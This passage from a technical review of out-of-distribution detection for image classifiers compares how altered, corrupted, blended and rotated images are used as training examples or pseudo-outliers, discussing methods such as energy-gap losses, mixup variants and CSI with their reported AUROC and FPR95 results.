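Choi and Chung present blurring as a way to correct detectors' tendency to treat images with little fine detail as familiar, and their results best support that modest claim. Their detector also gave its highest unfamiliarity scores to CIFAR-10's own blurry or barely recognisable photographs. It had still learned something about objects, since a linear classifier trained on its intermediate features reached 55.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.09% for the original detector's features and 36.55% for a random network's.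 Choi and Chung did not test whether it could distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, where sharpness would be of little help.

### Raising the energy of altered images

A soft target fixes how much probability each class should get on a corrupted image. Another approach only requires that the altered image look less familiar than an unaltered one. *OEST* (2023), short for Outlier Exposure by Simple Transformations, introduced this approach to use many alterations at once, including some that earlier work had considered useless. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) developed the theory and a new loss in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

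They call the altered images peripheral-distribution data because the images are neither properly ID nor properly OOD. They make them by rotating images, shuffling patches, covering a rectangle, adding noise, blurring, or applying a Sobel filter, which leaves only the edges. They then train an already trained classifier for ten more epochs, or passes through the data. They keep the usual loss on the original images and add a term that depends only on the energy E, which is lower for familiar images.

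In the original version, the added term for an ordinary image x and an altered image x⁺ is

max(0, E(x) + 25)² + max(0, −7 − E(x⁺))²

Nothing is added once ordinary images have energies below −25 and altered ones have energies above −7. An ordinary image at −20 adds 25 to the loss, and an altered one at −10 adds 9. Wu and colleagues object to such fixed limits. Energy corresponds to the negative logarithm of an image's probability density only up to a constant, and that constant changes as the network trains. They replace the limits with a loss on the difference, in which the constant cancels:

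−log σ((E(x⁺) − E(x))/10), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

If both images have the same energy, this comes to 0.69. A gap of 10 reduces it to 0.31 and a gap of 30 to 0.05.

Wu and colleagues prove a limited guarantee that this also helps with images that nobody altered. In the last layer of the network, two images whose features are a distance d apart can differ in energy by at most B·d, where B is the largest size the class weights can have. Suppose B is 2 and a rotated truck has an energy 10 above that of an ordinary photograph. An unknown object at distance 3 from the rotated truck must then have an energy at least 4 above the ordinary photograph's. At distance 6, its energy is no longer guaranteed to be higher. The guarantee therefore covers only images whose features are close to those of an altered image, and the proof assumes that OOD images are close enough.

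With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC of the energy score rose from 90.00% to 96.30%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 95.06% to 94.97%. Wu and colleagues also tried each alteration alone. The averages below are computed from the individual scores on six OOD test sets.

| Altered images used | AUROC on CIFAR-100 | AUROC on SVHN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.36% | 91.79% | 90.00% |
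| Gaussian noise | 83.68% | 87.84% | 88.03% |
| Sobel filter | 90.68% | 93.73% | 92.84% |
| Gaussian blur | 90.04% | 99.77% | 93.89% |
| Covered rectangle | 89.49% | 93.29% | 94.00% |
| Shuffled patches | 91.10% | 96.87% | 95.60% |
| Rotation | 91.49% | 99.17% | 95.66% |
| All six | 91.47% | 99.28% | 96.30% |

Noise made the detector worse, and blur worked best on the house numbers, much as Choi and Chung would predict. Rotation and shuffling helped most with the unfamiliar objects of CIFAR-100, a better near-OOD result than jigsaws or pixel noise gave in the previous section's experiments. The energy score's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell from 66.60% to 32.60%, but the score looks like a weak starting point, because a detector that compares an image's features with those of the nearest training images already reached 37.64% on the original network without further training.

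Altered images can also work better than collected outliers that are poorly suited to the test. For a network trained on handwritten Japanese characters and tested on handwritten digits, AUROC was 89.6% without outliers, 91.4% with CIFAR-10 photographs, 98.6% with altered characters and 99.8% with handwritten letters. The altered characters worked almost as well as the letters, which were nearly ideal outliers for this test.

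With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the average AUROC rose from 80.15% to 88.03%, but on CIFAR-10 images it fell from 79.05% to 75.22%. Techapanurak and colleagues saw the same failure on the same pair of datasets. Wu and colleagues suggest that some altered CIFAR-100 images overlap with CIFAR-10. This is puzzling, because such an overlap should raise the energy of CIFAR-10 images and make them easier to reject. It seems more likely that the network learned to give low energy to any sharp, upright, intact photograph in the CIFAR style, which would include nearly all CIFAR-10 images.

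Larger networks did not have the problem. With a ResNet-50, AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.27% to 94.56%, which would be a remarkable result for such similar datasets. But the baseline's results were strange, because its AUROC improved by three points between the ResNet-18 and the ResNet-50 while its FPR95 worsened from 59.21% to 91.35%. Another group needs to confirm the gain.

### When a corrupted truck must still be a truck

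A motorway camera has to recognise trucks in fog, so robustness tests use the same corruptions but count any answer except the original class as a mistake. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) tests its classifiers this way at all five severities and uses SVHN separately for OOD detection.

Detection tests also differ in how they treat corrupted images. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) applies corruptions at severity 5 to both ID and OOD images, and a good detector should still accept the ID ones. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) treats 19 CIFAR-10 corruptions, at five severities each, as 95 OOD datasets to detect. A detector that rejected every corrupted image would be perfect on the second test but useless on the first. The first test suits a user who wants to know whether the object belongs to a known class, while the second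 suits one checking whether the camera is working.

For a picture of a known class, the sensible cut-off depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than passing the image to a person. If passing it on is 0.3 times as bad as a wrong answer, the classifier should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 0.70. It would answer on a corruption that leaves accuracy at 0.85 and abstain on one that leaves it at 0.46. The cut-off would be higher in a hospital, where a wrong answer about a blurred scan could be far worse than a second look.

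However, an unknown vehicle should be rejected in any weather, and a single familiarity score can't always distinguish it from a known vehicle in bad weather. Under the soft targets, a truck in fog and an unknown vehicle on a clear day might both have an entropy of 1.88. The truck's most probable class would still be correct, since the true class has the highest probability as long as a is above chance. The uniform target doesn't train the network to preserve that ranking, so rejecting corrupted images may reduce accuracy in bad weather as well as on clean photographs.

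Energy can rise without any change in the class probabilities, so in principle a network could classify a blurred truck as a truck with full confidence and still mark it as unusual. Wu and colleagues' loss doesn't train the network to do this, because it uses class labels only for the unaltered images. A natural next experiment would be to use the original labels for mildly altered images too.

Corruption also makes detection harder. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of 3.1 million images for research on OOD detection, includes a test in which the researchers added increasing amounts of noise to an almond classifier's images. Detection generally deteriorated, except that a nearest-neighbour detector improved at the two highest noise levels on the less similar OOD images.

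Training can make a classifier more robust to corruption without making it worse at detecting unfamiliar images. *Informed Mixing* (2025) trains classifiers on blends of training images and reports that they lose less accuracy under corruption at almost every severity. On CIFAR-10, the method detected CIFAR-100 and SVHN images at least as well as earlier methods.

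## Is a blend of two training images an outlier or a training example?

Blur and fog weaken the evidence for an image's class, whereas blending in a second photograph adds evidence for another class. A picture that is half cat and half dog, for example, has no single correct label. Researchers have used such blends both as extra training examples and as outliers, with very different effects on outlier detection.

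### One picture, three possible targets

Mixup averages two images pixel by pixel, like a double exposure. Let x_A and x_B be the images, y_A and y_B their labels written as lists of class probabilities, and λ a weight between 0 and 1. Then

blend = λ·x_A + (1 − λ)·x_B

target = λ·y_A + (1 − λ)·y_B

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into the other:

blend = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B

M is a grid with 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. λ is now the share of the picture that comes from x_A, and the target has the same form as in mixup. The stitched images of Sinha and colleagues correspond to a rectangle that covers exactly half the picture.

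Both methods began as data augmentation, to make classifiers more accurate. But nothing about the picture itself dictates the target. With ten classes, an equal blend of a cat and a dog could have any of these:

| Target | Cat | Dog | Each of the other eight | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Uniform | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Neither cat nor dog | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 2.08 |

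The half-and-half target trains the network to recognise both animals and to shift its confidence gradually from one to the other as λ changes. The blend gets a lower top probability than a clean photograph, but only as any ambiguous picture would. The uniform target trains the network to reject the picture, even though it contains strong evidence for two known classes. The "neither cat nor dog" target is odd if taken literally, since it gives "truck" a higher probability than "cat". For detection, it works much like the uniform target, because no class gets more than 0.125.

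The right choice also depends on λ. A blend that is 95% cat is still a picture of a cat, so a uniform target would be wrong. Mixup accounts for this by setting the target for cat to 0.95.

Most methods draw λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, where a small α favours values near 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, about 67% of mixup blends are at least 90% one image, and only 6% contain between 40% and 60% of each. With α = 1, each of these groups makes up 20% of blends. With α = 10, almost no blends are at least 90% one image, and 63% contain between 40% and 60% of each. Rejecting blends drawn with α = 0.2 would therefore mostly mean rejecting ordinary photographs.

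### Averaging ten images

Averaging more images makes it much less likely that any one of them remains recognisable. Zhao, Cao and Lin (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data*, averaged ten randomly chosen training images with equal weights. They assumed that the result belongs to none of its ingredients' classes. For each blend they picked one of those classes, k, at random and added this loss:

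−log(1 − f_k)

If the network gives the denied class a probability of 0.90, the loss is 2.30, and at 0.10 it is 0.11. A network that recognised every image in the blend could still be fully confident and have zero loss, by putting all its probability on a class missing from the blend. Ten images drawn from ten equally common classes usually cover only six or seven of them, so a missing class is nearly always available.

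In practice, ten superimposed photographs are hard to tell apart. If the network can't identify them, every class is equally likely to be the denied one, and the average loss is lowest when each class gets 0.10. Denying the classes then has the same effect as the uniform target. This may be why AUROC got only about 1% worse when Zhao and colleagues replaced the denied classes with ordinary labels, softened labels or random probabilities.

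They fine-tuned a normally trained ResNet-18 with blends making up half of each batch, and used the maximum softmax probability as the score. AUROC, averaged over eight OOD test sets, rose from 78.7% to 82.4% for CIFAR-10 and from 92.7% to 95.8% for SVHN digits. For a ten-class set of larger photographs, it rose from 75.1% to 78.6%. Detection improved with more images per blend until the gains levelled off at about twenty. Blends of five still looked like the original photographs.

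However, the CIFAR-10 average is hard to interpret because three of the eight "unfamiliar" sets contain only CIFAR-10 classes (dogs in one, cats and dogs in another, and birds in the third). A detector therefore improved its score by rejecting animals that the classifier should recognize. CIFAR-100 is a fairer test, where the method reached 89.8%, compared with 88.7% for outlier exposure with noisy training images and 84.4% for ordinary mixup training.

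Zhao and colleagues also kept their loss but replaced the blends with other images. Noise worked less well than blends, and rotated photographs worked worst. Wu and colleagues had found rotation the most useful of their single alterations, but they only raised the energy of rotated images, whereas Zhao and colleagues' loss trains the network to treat a rotated truck as something other than a truck.

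A year later, *Towards Reliable AI Model Deployments* (Choi and Na, 2023) gave similar blends of five to ten images the uniform target. Its method, Multiple Input Mixup, needs only one extra epoch of training. After blending, the method also changes the colours at random, rotates the image by up to 90 degrees and shifts it sideways or vertically.

With a Wide ResNet, average AUROC over seven test sets rose from 91.3% to 96.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.3% to 88.0% on CIFAR-100. Even one epoch lowered accuracy, from 94.84% to 94.47% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.95% to 74.41% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gains in AUROC varied widely across test sets. AUROC rose from 74.6% to 91.7% on shrunken Tiny ImageNet photographs, but only from 73.9% to 74.1% on the scenery of Places365. Techapanurak and colleagues' soft targets had produced a similar increase on shrunken images.

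Averaging images lowers contrast, so a network could reject the blends for looking grey and smooth, which has nothing to do with unfamiliar objects. The average of ten unrelated images has about a third of the contrast of a single photograph (1/√10, or 0.32). Random colour changes after blending make this clue less reliable, which may be why Choi and Na found that the extra alterations improved detection, though they give no separate figures.

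They also claim to beat outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, by 88.0% to 71.8%. But their version of outlier exposure did worse than the unmodified classifier, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues' original had clearly improved detection on that dataset. The gap is therefore probably due more to the poor baseline than to the blends. On CIFAR-10, where their baseline worked as expected, collected outliers did better than blends, by 98.2% to 97.0%.

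### Blending first and corrupting afterwards

Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions*, start with a geometric objection to blending. A mixup blend always lies on the straight line between two training images. Blends can therefore fill the space between the classes, but they leave the space beyond them empty. (A CutMix image generally lies off that line, so the objection applies to it only loosely.)

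To fix this, they paste a rectangle from one image into an image of a different class, then apply a randomly chosen corruption, such as fog, noise or blur, at one of the five ImageNet-C severities. They make one such outlier for each training image, put all the outliers in an extra "none of these" class, and use the probability of that class as the detection score.

The table compares several kinds of image in the extra class. The results come from a DenseNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They are averages over test sets of scenery, digits and Tiny ImageNet photographs. The first row shows an ordinary classifier scored by its maximum softmax probability.

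| Images in the extra class | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 93.5% |
| Mixup blends | 39.4% | 90.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 28.5% | 93.2% |
| CutMix blends | 16.8% | 92.7% |
| Corrupted photographs | 2.0% | 99.4% |
| Pasted, then corrupted | 1.6% | 99.5% |

Blends alone were poor outliers. They reduced FPR95 but also lowered AUROC below that of the ordinary classifier. Corruption alone did almost as well as the full method, so pasting added very little.

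A toy experiment gave the same ranking. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues trained small networks on points arranged in two crescents, one per class, then measured the area without training points that each network still assigned to a known class. A smaller area means a tighter boundary. The area was 5.65 after ordinary training, which used no outliers, and rose to 8.20 with blended points as outliers. It fell to 0.40 with corrupted points and 0.37 with both steps.

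FPR95 also depended on the size of the pasted rectangle. It was 22.2% when each image supplied between 40% and 60% of the picture, 15.9% when the range was 10–90%, and 0.2% when any share was allowed. The wider ranges include nearly whole photographs, which would do harm under a uniform target without corruption. Here they were corrupted, and corrupted photographs were already the best outliers in the table.

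Hebbalaguppe and colleagues suggest predicting how useful outliers will be from their entropy (the average entropy of an ordinary classifier's predictions on them) and their diversity (how much the images vary). Entropy was 0.33 for pasted images, 0.38 for corrupted ones and 0.80 for images with both alterations. Diversity rose in the same order, from 2.30 to 2.68 and 3.40, while FPR95 fell from 6.3% to 4.5% and 1.7%. This is thin evidence for a general rule, because it rests mainly on three kinds of image and one test set, and the pasted images had a better AUROC (98.6%) than the corrupted ones (97.4%). The pasted images' entropy of 0.33 is less than half that of an even split between two classes, so an ordinary classifier evidently still favours one class in most of them.

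On CIFAR-100, the full method lowered FPR95 from 78.3% to 2.9% and accuracy by a point to 76.8%. The only near-OOD images in the main tests were cropped or shrunken Tiny ImageNet photographs, and neither CIFAR dataset served as the unfamiliar set for the other. In a small demonstration, a CIFAR-10 network assigned a cougar, a tiger and a lioness to the extra class with probabilities of 0.88 to 1.00, although each resembles a cat. Three pictures from the internet can't establish much, and another experiment suggests that something other than species may explain the result. The researchers showed the CIFAR-10 network dogs from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. It rejected 78.5% of them, while the ordinary classifier rejected 37.7%. The researchers count this as success at detecting a change of style, but it is a serious failure for a user who wants dogs labelled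 as dogs.

### Mixing features to get further away

In *ARES*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025) treat some blends as training examples and others as outliers. They argue that earlier methods make outliers that are too close to the training images they came from. They first mix each photograph with fractals, computer-generated patterns that repeat at many scales. These mixtures keep the photographs' labels and serve as the familiar images.

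The network then extracts features from the mixtures, and the researchers blend pairs of feature lists the way mixup blends pixels. They fit a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the blended features, draw 10,000 of them and keep the 128 least likely under that distribution. These 128 serve as the outliers, which are only lists of numbers with no corresponding picture. A final loss pushes the energies of familiar and outlier features apart.

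ARES had an average FPR95 over five test sets of 8.6% on CIFAR-10 and 38.1% on CIFAR-100. VOS, an earlier method that picks unlikely features without mixing, had 32.3% and 71.6%. Part of the gap comes from longer training, because ARES ran for 500 epochs and most of the competing methods for 100. With 100 epochs, ARES had 13.5% on CIFAR-10, still much better than VOS.

Mixup contributed less to this than the design suggests. On one set of scene photographs, FPR95 was 6.00% for the full method, 7.05% without feature blending and 11.25% without the fractals. Jung and colleagues elsewhere report 4.80% and 6.12% for the full method on the same photographs, so the one-point difference from removing feature blending could easily be chance. The fractals seem to matter more, and they come from outside the training set.

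Mixture Outlier Exposure blends training images with real outliers instead of with each other. The mixing weight has a clearer meaning here than in a cat–dog blend, because more of the outlier should make the image less familiar. But the method needs a collected outlier set, which pseudo-outliers are supposed to make unnecessary. When Jung and colleagues ran it, its average FPR95 was 32.2% on CIFAR-10 and 63.2% on CIFAR-100.

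### When mixup makes a detector worse

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, reported that networks trained with mixup, which blends training images as data augmentation, were less overconfident on OOD images and random noise. However, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that training with mixup could make OOD detection worse.

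They started from a puzzle in torchvision, a popular library of pretrained networks. It offers many of them in two versions, and the newer version's training recipe adds mixup, CutMix and several other techniques. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the newer recipe raised accuracy from 76.18% to 80.92%, but its effect on AUROC depended on the score.

| Detection score | Older recipe | Newer recipe |
|---|---|---|
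| Energy | 82.68% | 52.88% |
| Largest logit | 83.02% | 72.84% |
| Generalised entropy | 83.31% | 82.46% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 80.64% | 79.91% |

With the energy score, the newer network was barely better than chance at detecting outliers. Detection hardly changed with a form of entropy computed from the same network's probabilities, or with distances between features. The network still contained most of the information needed for detection, but the overall level of its logits no longer reflected it.

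To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 200 ImageNet classes, adding one technique at a time. Erasing random rectangles or altering colours made little difference. Two techniques that change the labels, blending and label smoothing, lowered the AUROC of the largest logit. Label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to all the others on every training image, lowered it from 87.0% to 84.0%, and mixup and CutMix together lowered it to 85.1%. Label smoothing doesn't change the images, so softened labels can evidently lower the AUROC on their own.

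They argue that this happens because both techniques reduce the pressure to raise the correct class's logit. The largest logit fell by a larger proportion for ID images than for OOD ones, whereas an equal drop for all images would have been harmless. Suppose the largest logit averages 20 for known objects and 12 for unknown ones. If the first falls by 30% and the second by 10%, they become 14 and 10.8, and the gap shrinks from 8 to 3.2. Individual images vary around these averages, so with a smaller gap, many more unknown objects would score above known ones.

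This also helps reconcile the finding with the earlier one. A network can become less overconfident on unknown objects and still get worse at detecting them if its confidence in known objects falls even more. AUROC, the measure of detection, depends only on how the scores rank known and unknown objects, not on how high the scores are.

The blending weight explains another part of the disagreement. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) proposed RegMixup, which adds mixup's loss to the ordinary loss on clean images. They presented it as improving both accuracy and robustness to OOD data. The supplement to *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* tests all three methods on the same 200 classes. With the largest logit as the score, ordinary training gives an AUROC of 87.0%.

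| α | Mixup | CutMix | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (mostly nearly clean) | 86.5% | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| 1 | 84.7% | 82.5% | 82.1% |
| 10 (mostly near half and half) | 81.8% | 81.6% | 87.0% |

Mild mixup was almost harmless, so studies using small and large α could easily get different results. CutMix was worse at every setting. RegMixup showed the opposite trend, matching ordinary training only when blending was strong. A plausible reason is that RegMixup keeps the full labels on clean images. Strong blends look different from clean images, so the network can make softer predictions on them without lowering its logits on clean photographs. Weak blends look nearly the same as clean images, so the two loss terms conflict.

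That account doesn't explain why RegMixup, which also trains on clean images, did five points worse than plain mixup at α = 0.2. Adding clean images should have moved the result closer to that of ordinary training.

Datasets differ too. On CIFAR-10, blending lowered AUROC for the largest logit but raised it for nearest-neighbour distances, from 90.6% to 91.6% on near-OOD images and from 93.0% to 94.3% on far-OOD ones. (Another table in the supplement appears to swap the mixup and label-smoothing rows for CIFAR-10, so these figures are less certain than the rest.)

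### Repairing the logits

Xiong and colleagues offer a quick repair and a slower one. The quick one, AugDelete, retrains only the network's last layer, on clean images with ordinary labels, so it can't undo damage to the features. For the newer ResNet-50, it raised the AUROC of the largest logit from 72.84% to 83.08%, about the same as with the older training recipe, while accuracy fell only from 80.92% to 80.31%. A tenth of the training images was enough for most of the gain. FPR95 improved from 84.75% to 63.11% but remained worse than the older recipe's 53.02%.

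AugRevise trains a new network and uses each blend as both a training example and a mild outlier. It drops label smoothing and keeps RegMixup's two terms, so a blend still has its half-and-half label. It then adds a loss that is lowest when the blend's energy exceeds the clean image's by

−log max(λ, 1 − λ)

The desired gap is 0.69 for an equal blend, 0.11 for a 90–10 blend, and zero for an unblended image. The requirement therefore weakens as the image becomes more ordinary, much as Techapanurak and colleagues' targets did for mild corruption. The network can meet it and still predict the classes of both source images, because energy can rise while the class probabilities stay the same. After training, AugDelete retrains the last layer.

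The supplement gives these results for CIFAR-100, again using the largest logit. The near-OOD images come from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

| Training | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.05% | 79.67% | 77.25% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 77.57% | 72.68% | 79.69% |
| RegMixup | 82.22% | 82.40% | 80.43% |
| RegMixup with the energy gap | 83.34% | 85.20% | 81.22% |

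The last row shows gains in both near-OOD detection and accuracy. The near-OOD gain is only a little over two points, but training with corrupted images had made similar networks worse at rejecting CIFAR-10 photographs. On the 200 ImageNet classes, the complete AugRevise recipe raised average AUROC from 87.00% to 87.88% and lowered FPR95 from 46.90% to 41.72%.

Xiong and colleagues' main experiment compares the energy gap with mixup's own labels, not with a uniform target on the same blends. Training three networks on the same equal blends, each with a different target from the cat-and-dog table, would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the image.

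## What does a network gain from naming the transformation instead of rejecting the image?

A network trained to name the rotation applied to a photograph has an exact target, because the angle is known. Any target for a shuffled, foggy or blended image depends on a judgement about how much of the original class is left. How well the network names the rotation can also serve as a score of how familiar the image is.

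### Failing to name a rotation

To tell how far a picture of a truck has turned, a network has to know something about trucks, such as that the wheels belong at the bottom. That knowledge is of little use on a jellyfish. At test time, the detector turns the new image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, runs all four copies through the network, and records the probability of the correct angle for each. A network trained on trucks might produce these numbers:

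| Rotation applied | Truck | Jellyfish |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 90° | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 180° | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 270° | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.40 |

Guessing would average 0.25. With a threshold of 0.70, the detector accepts the truck and rejects the jellyfish. Some methods average the negative logarithms instead, which gives 0.06 for the truck, 1.02 for the jellyfish and 1.39 for guessing.

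This score measures how easy an image is to orient, which isn't quite the same as familiarity. An unfamiliar bus has wheels at the bottom and sky at the top, so it may score as well as a familiar truck. Gravel photographed from above has no right way up, so even a network trained on it can score no better than 0.25, which makes gravel look completely unfamiliar. Training the network to reject rotated gravel also lowered the classifier's confidence in gravel itself. Training it to name the rotation instead limits the mistake to the rotation score.

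Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, used 72 combinations of flips, shifts and rotations. They trained each network on a single class, without class labels, and used the dataset's other classes as the OOD images. Their simplest score was the average in the table above, taken over all 72 combinations. A slightly better score used all 72 probabilities the network gave for each altered copy, and measured how typical that set of probabilities was of the training class.

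On CIFAR-10, the new method averaged 86.0% AUROC over the ten classes, compared with 64.8% for the best earlier method. On larger photographs of cats and dogs, it reached 88.8%, while no earlier method averaged above 52.5%. It did much worse on varied classes. When trained on broad groups of CIFAR-100 classes, it reached only 58.0% for invertebrates other than insects and 59.1% for household electrical devices.

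Three small tests with handwritten digits show what the score depends on.

| Training digit | OOD digit | Network has to detect | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | Mirroring | 64.6% |
| 3 | 8 | Mirroring | 95.7% |
| 8 | 3 | A shift of 7 pixels | 91.9% |

A mirrored 8 looks like an ordinary 8, so a network trained on 8s learns little from mirroring. In the reverse test, the detector rejects 8s largely because their symmetry makes mirroring impossible to detect, and less because they are new. Shifting gives better evidence that the method learns about the digit itself. A shifted 3 should be as easy to spot as a shifted 8, yet the network trained on 8s did badly enough on 3s for the detector to identify them as outliers.

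Golan and El-Yaniv also found that adding blur, sharpening or brightness changes to the list of transformations made detection worse. They suspect that these changes destroy features the network needs.

### A rotation head on an ordinary classifier

A classifier that already has class labels can learn to name rotations as a side task. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, added a rotation head to a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained both heads together:

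loss = CE(class probabilities, true class) + Σ_r CE(rotation probabilities for the image turned by r, r)

The sum runs over the four angles. The detection score combines the outputs of the two heads. An image counts as more unfamiliar if its class probabilities are nearly equal or if the network predicts its rotations poorly.

The table compares this with the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. FPR95 here is the rate at which familiar images are wrongly rejected. The average covers eight test sets, three of which are synthetic noise or blobs.

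| OOD test set | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, with rotations | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, with rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN digits | 91.9% | 98.9% | 25.7% | 2.7% |
| Textures | 87.9% | 97.4% | 45.4% | 8.9% |
| Places365 | 87.7% | 92.2% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 90.9% | 45.9% | 44.9% |
| Average | 91.4% | 96.2% | 28.7% | 16.0% |

On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose by almost four points but FPR95 barely changed. FPR95 depends on the unfamiliar images that most resemble familiar ones, and those evidently remained as hard to detect as before. Presumably they include animals and vehicles that stand upright on the ground, like those in CIFAR-10.

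Adding the rotation head raised the classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 95.5% on clean images, and from 72.3% to 76.9% on average on corrupted ones. When Techapanurak and colleagues trained a network to reject corrupted photographs, its accuracy on clean ones fell by two and a half points. The experiments used different datasets and kinds of alteration, but the difference in results makes sense. Training with the uniform target teaches the network to ignore whatever is still recognisable in an altered image, while training it to name the rotation rewards it for finding features, such as wheels, that show which way up the image is.

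Hendrycks and colleagues also repeated the one-class tests. Their network had separate heads for rotation, vertical shift and horizontal shift. On CIFAR-10, rotation alone gave an average AUROC of 83.3%, and adding the shifts raised it to 90.1%. A network trained with collected outliers instead reached 87.3%, and combining the two methods gave 95.6%. Naming transformations and rejecting real outliers apparently teach different things. (They list the method of Golan and El-Yaniv at 82.3%, below the 86.0% in the original paper, so the size of the improvement over it is uncertain.)

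### Pushing an image away from its own rotated copies

A rotation head has only four possible answers, so a network can do well without learning much about any individual image. CSI, a method from Tack and colleagues, gives the network a harder task. It builds on SimCLR, a form of the contrastive learning described in the first section.

CSI's light alterations, which preserve an image's identity, are cropping, mirroring, colour changes and conversion to grey. Its shifting transformations are rotations.

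Each training batch starts with 128 photographs. Turning each one by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives 512 images, and making two lightly altered copies of each gives 1,024. For every copy x, the only positive example, which the loss pulls closer, is the other light copy of the same photograph at the same rotation. The remaining 1,022 copies are negatives, which the loss pushes away, and six of them show the same photograph at a different angle. An extra head names the rotation. If ℓ(x) is the contrastive loss from the first section, with τ set to 0.5, the full loss is

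L = average of ℓ(x) + λ · average of −log p(correct rotation | x)

with λ set to 1.

An upside-down photograph of a truck is a negative for the upright photograph, but it also has a positive of its own. The network must place two lightly augmented copies of the upside-down truck close together and away from every other upside-down photograph in the batch. To do that, it has to represent what each upside-down photograph shows rather than group them all together as rejects.

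Tack and colleagues also tried adding collected outliers to the contrastive loss as negatives, which made detection worse. They attribute this to the same property of the loss, which trains the network to tell the outliers apart from one another. When the negatives are rotated training images instead, learning to tell them apart teaches the network about the known classes.

### A score summed over four rotations

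After training, CSI measures two things about a new image's features z(x). One is the cosine similarity to the nearest training image. The other is the length ‖z(x)‖ of the feature list, which tends to be larger for familiar images. The basic score multiplies them:

s(x) = (similarity to the nearest training image) · ‖z(x)‖

A familiar image with similarity 0.95 and length 20 scores 19, while an unfamiliar one with similarity 0.80 and length 12 scores 9.6. The difference in length is surprising because the loss uses only the direction of the features. Tack and colleagues suspect that lengthening the features is an easy way for the network to bring two copies of an image closer in angle. On one-class CIFAR-10, length alone gave an AUROC of 92.7%, similarity alone 90.1%, and their product 93.3%.

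The full detector computes s for all four rotations of the new image, comparing each copy with training images turned by the same angle. It also takes the rotation head's logit for the correct angle:

score(x) = Σ_r [ s(x turned by r) / (average s at r) + (correct logit at r) / (average correct logit at r) ]

Both averages come from the training images, so an average training image scores 2 for each angle, or 8 in total. A new image scores lower if its features are unusual at any angle or its rotation is hard to identify.

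The final version also averages over random slight alterations of the test image. Using 40 samples instead of 4 raised AUROC from 92.2% to 94.1% but took ten times the computation. The search for the nearest training image can take less computation if the training images are replaced with a set of representative features 1% as large, which lowered AUROC by only 0.1 points.

### The same alteration as a positive and as a negative

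The main ablation in CSI tests whether the network should learn to ignore an alteration or detect it. Tack and colleagues started from plain SimCLR, which averaged 87.9% AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10. They then added one alteration at a time, either to the light alterations, whose copies are used as positives, or to the shifting ones, whose copies are used as negatives.

| Added alteration | As a positive | As a negative |
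|---|---|---|
| Covered rectangle | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Sobel filter | 85.0% | 88.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Shuffled patches | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Rotation | 76.5% | 94.3% |

All six transformations worked better as negatives than as positives. Rotation and shuffling hurt most as positives and helped most as negatives. When rotated copies are positives, the network learns to give a truck the same features whichever way up it is, and so loses information about how its parts are arranged. The detector seems to need that information to tell one kind of object from another.

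The right-hand column reflects the naming head and the summed score as well as the change of sign. Tack and colleagues tested the parts of the loss separately for rotation. Naming alone gave 88.6%, hardly better than plain SimCLR. Contrasting an image with its rotated copies gave 91.6% without naming, and combining the two gave 94.3%. Most of the gain from using rotation as a negative therefore doesn't depend on the naming head, although naming adds 2.7 points when combined with the contrast.

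Much of the improvement comes from better features. On the fully trained network, the basic score s, computed from a single unrotated copy of the test image, reached 91.3%. So more than half of the 6.4-point gain over SimCLR remains without rotating the test image.

CSI also did better than earlier methods on other one-class tests. On the broad CIFAR-100 groups, its AUROC was 89.6%, compared with 79.8% for naming rotations and shifts. But similar classes remained difficult. A detector trained only on cats ranked a random cat above a random dog just 67.0% of the time, and one trained only on trucks ranked trucks above cars 72.3% of the time.

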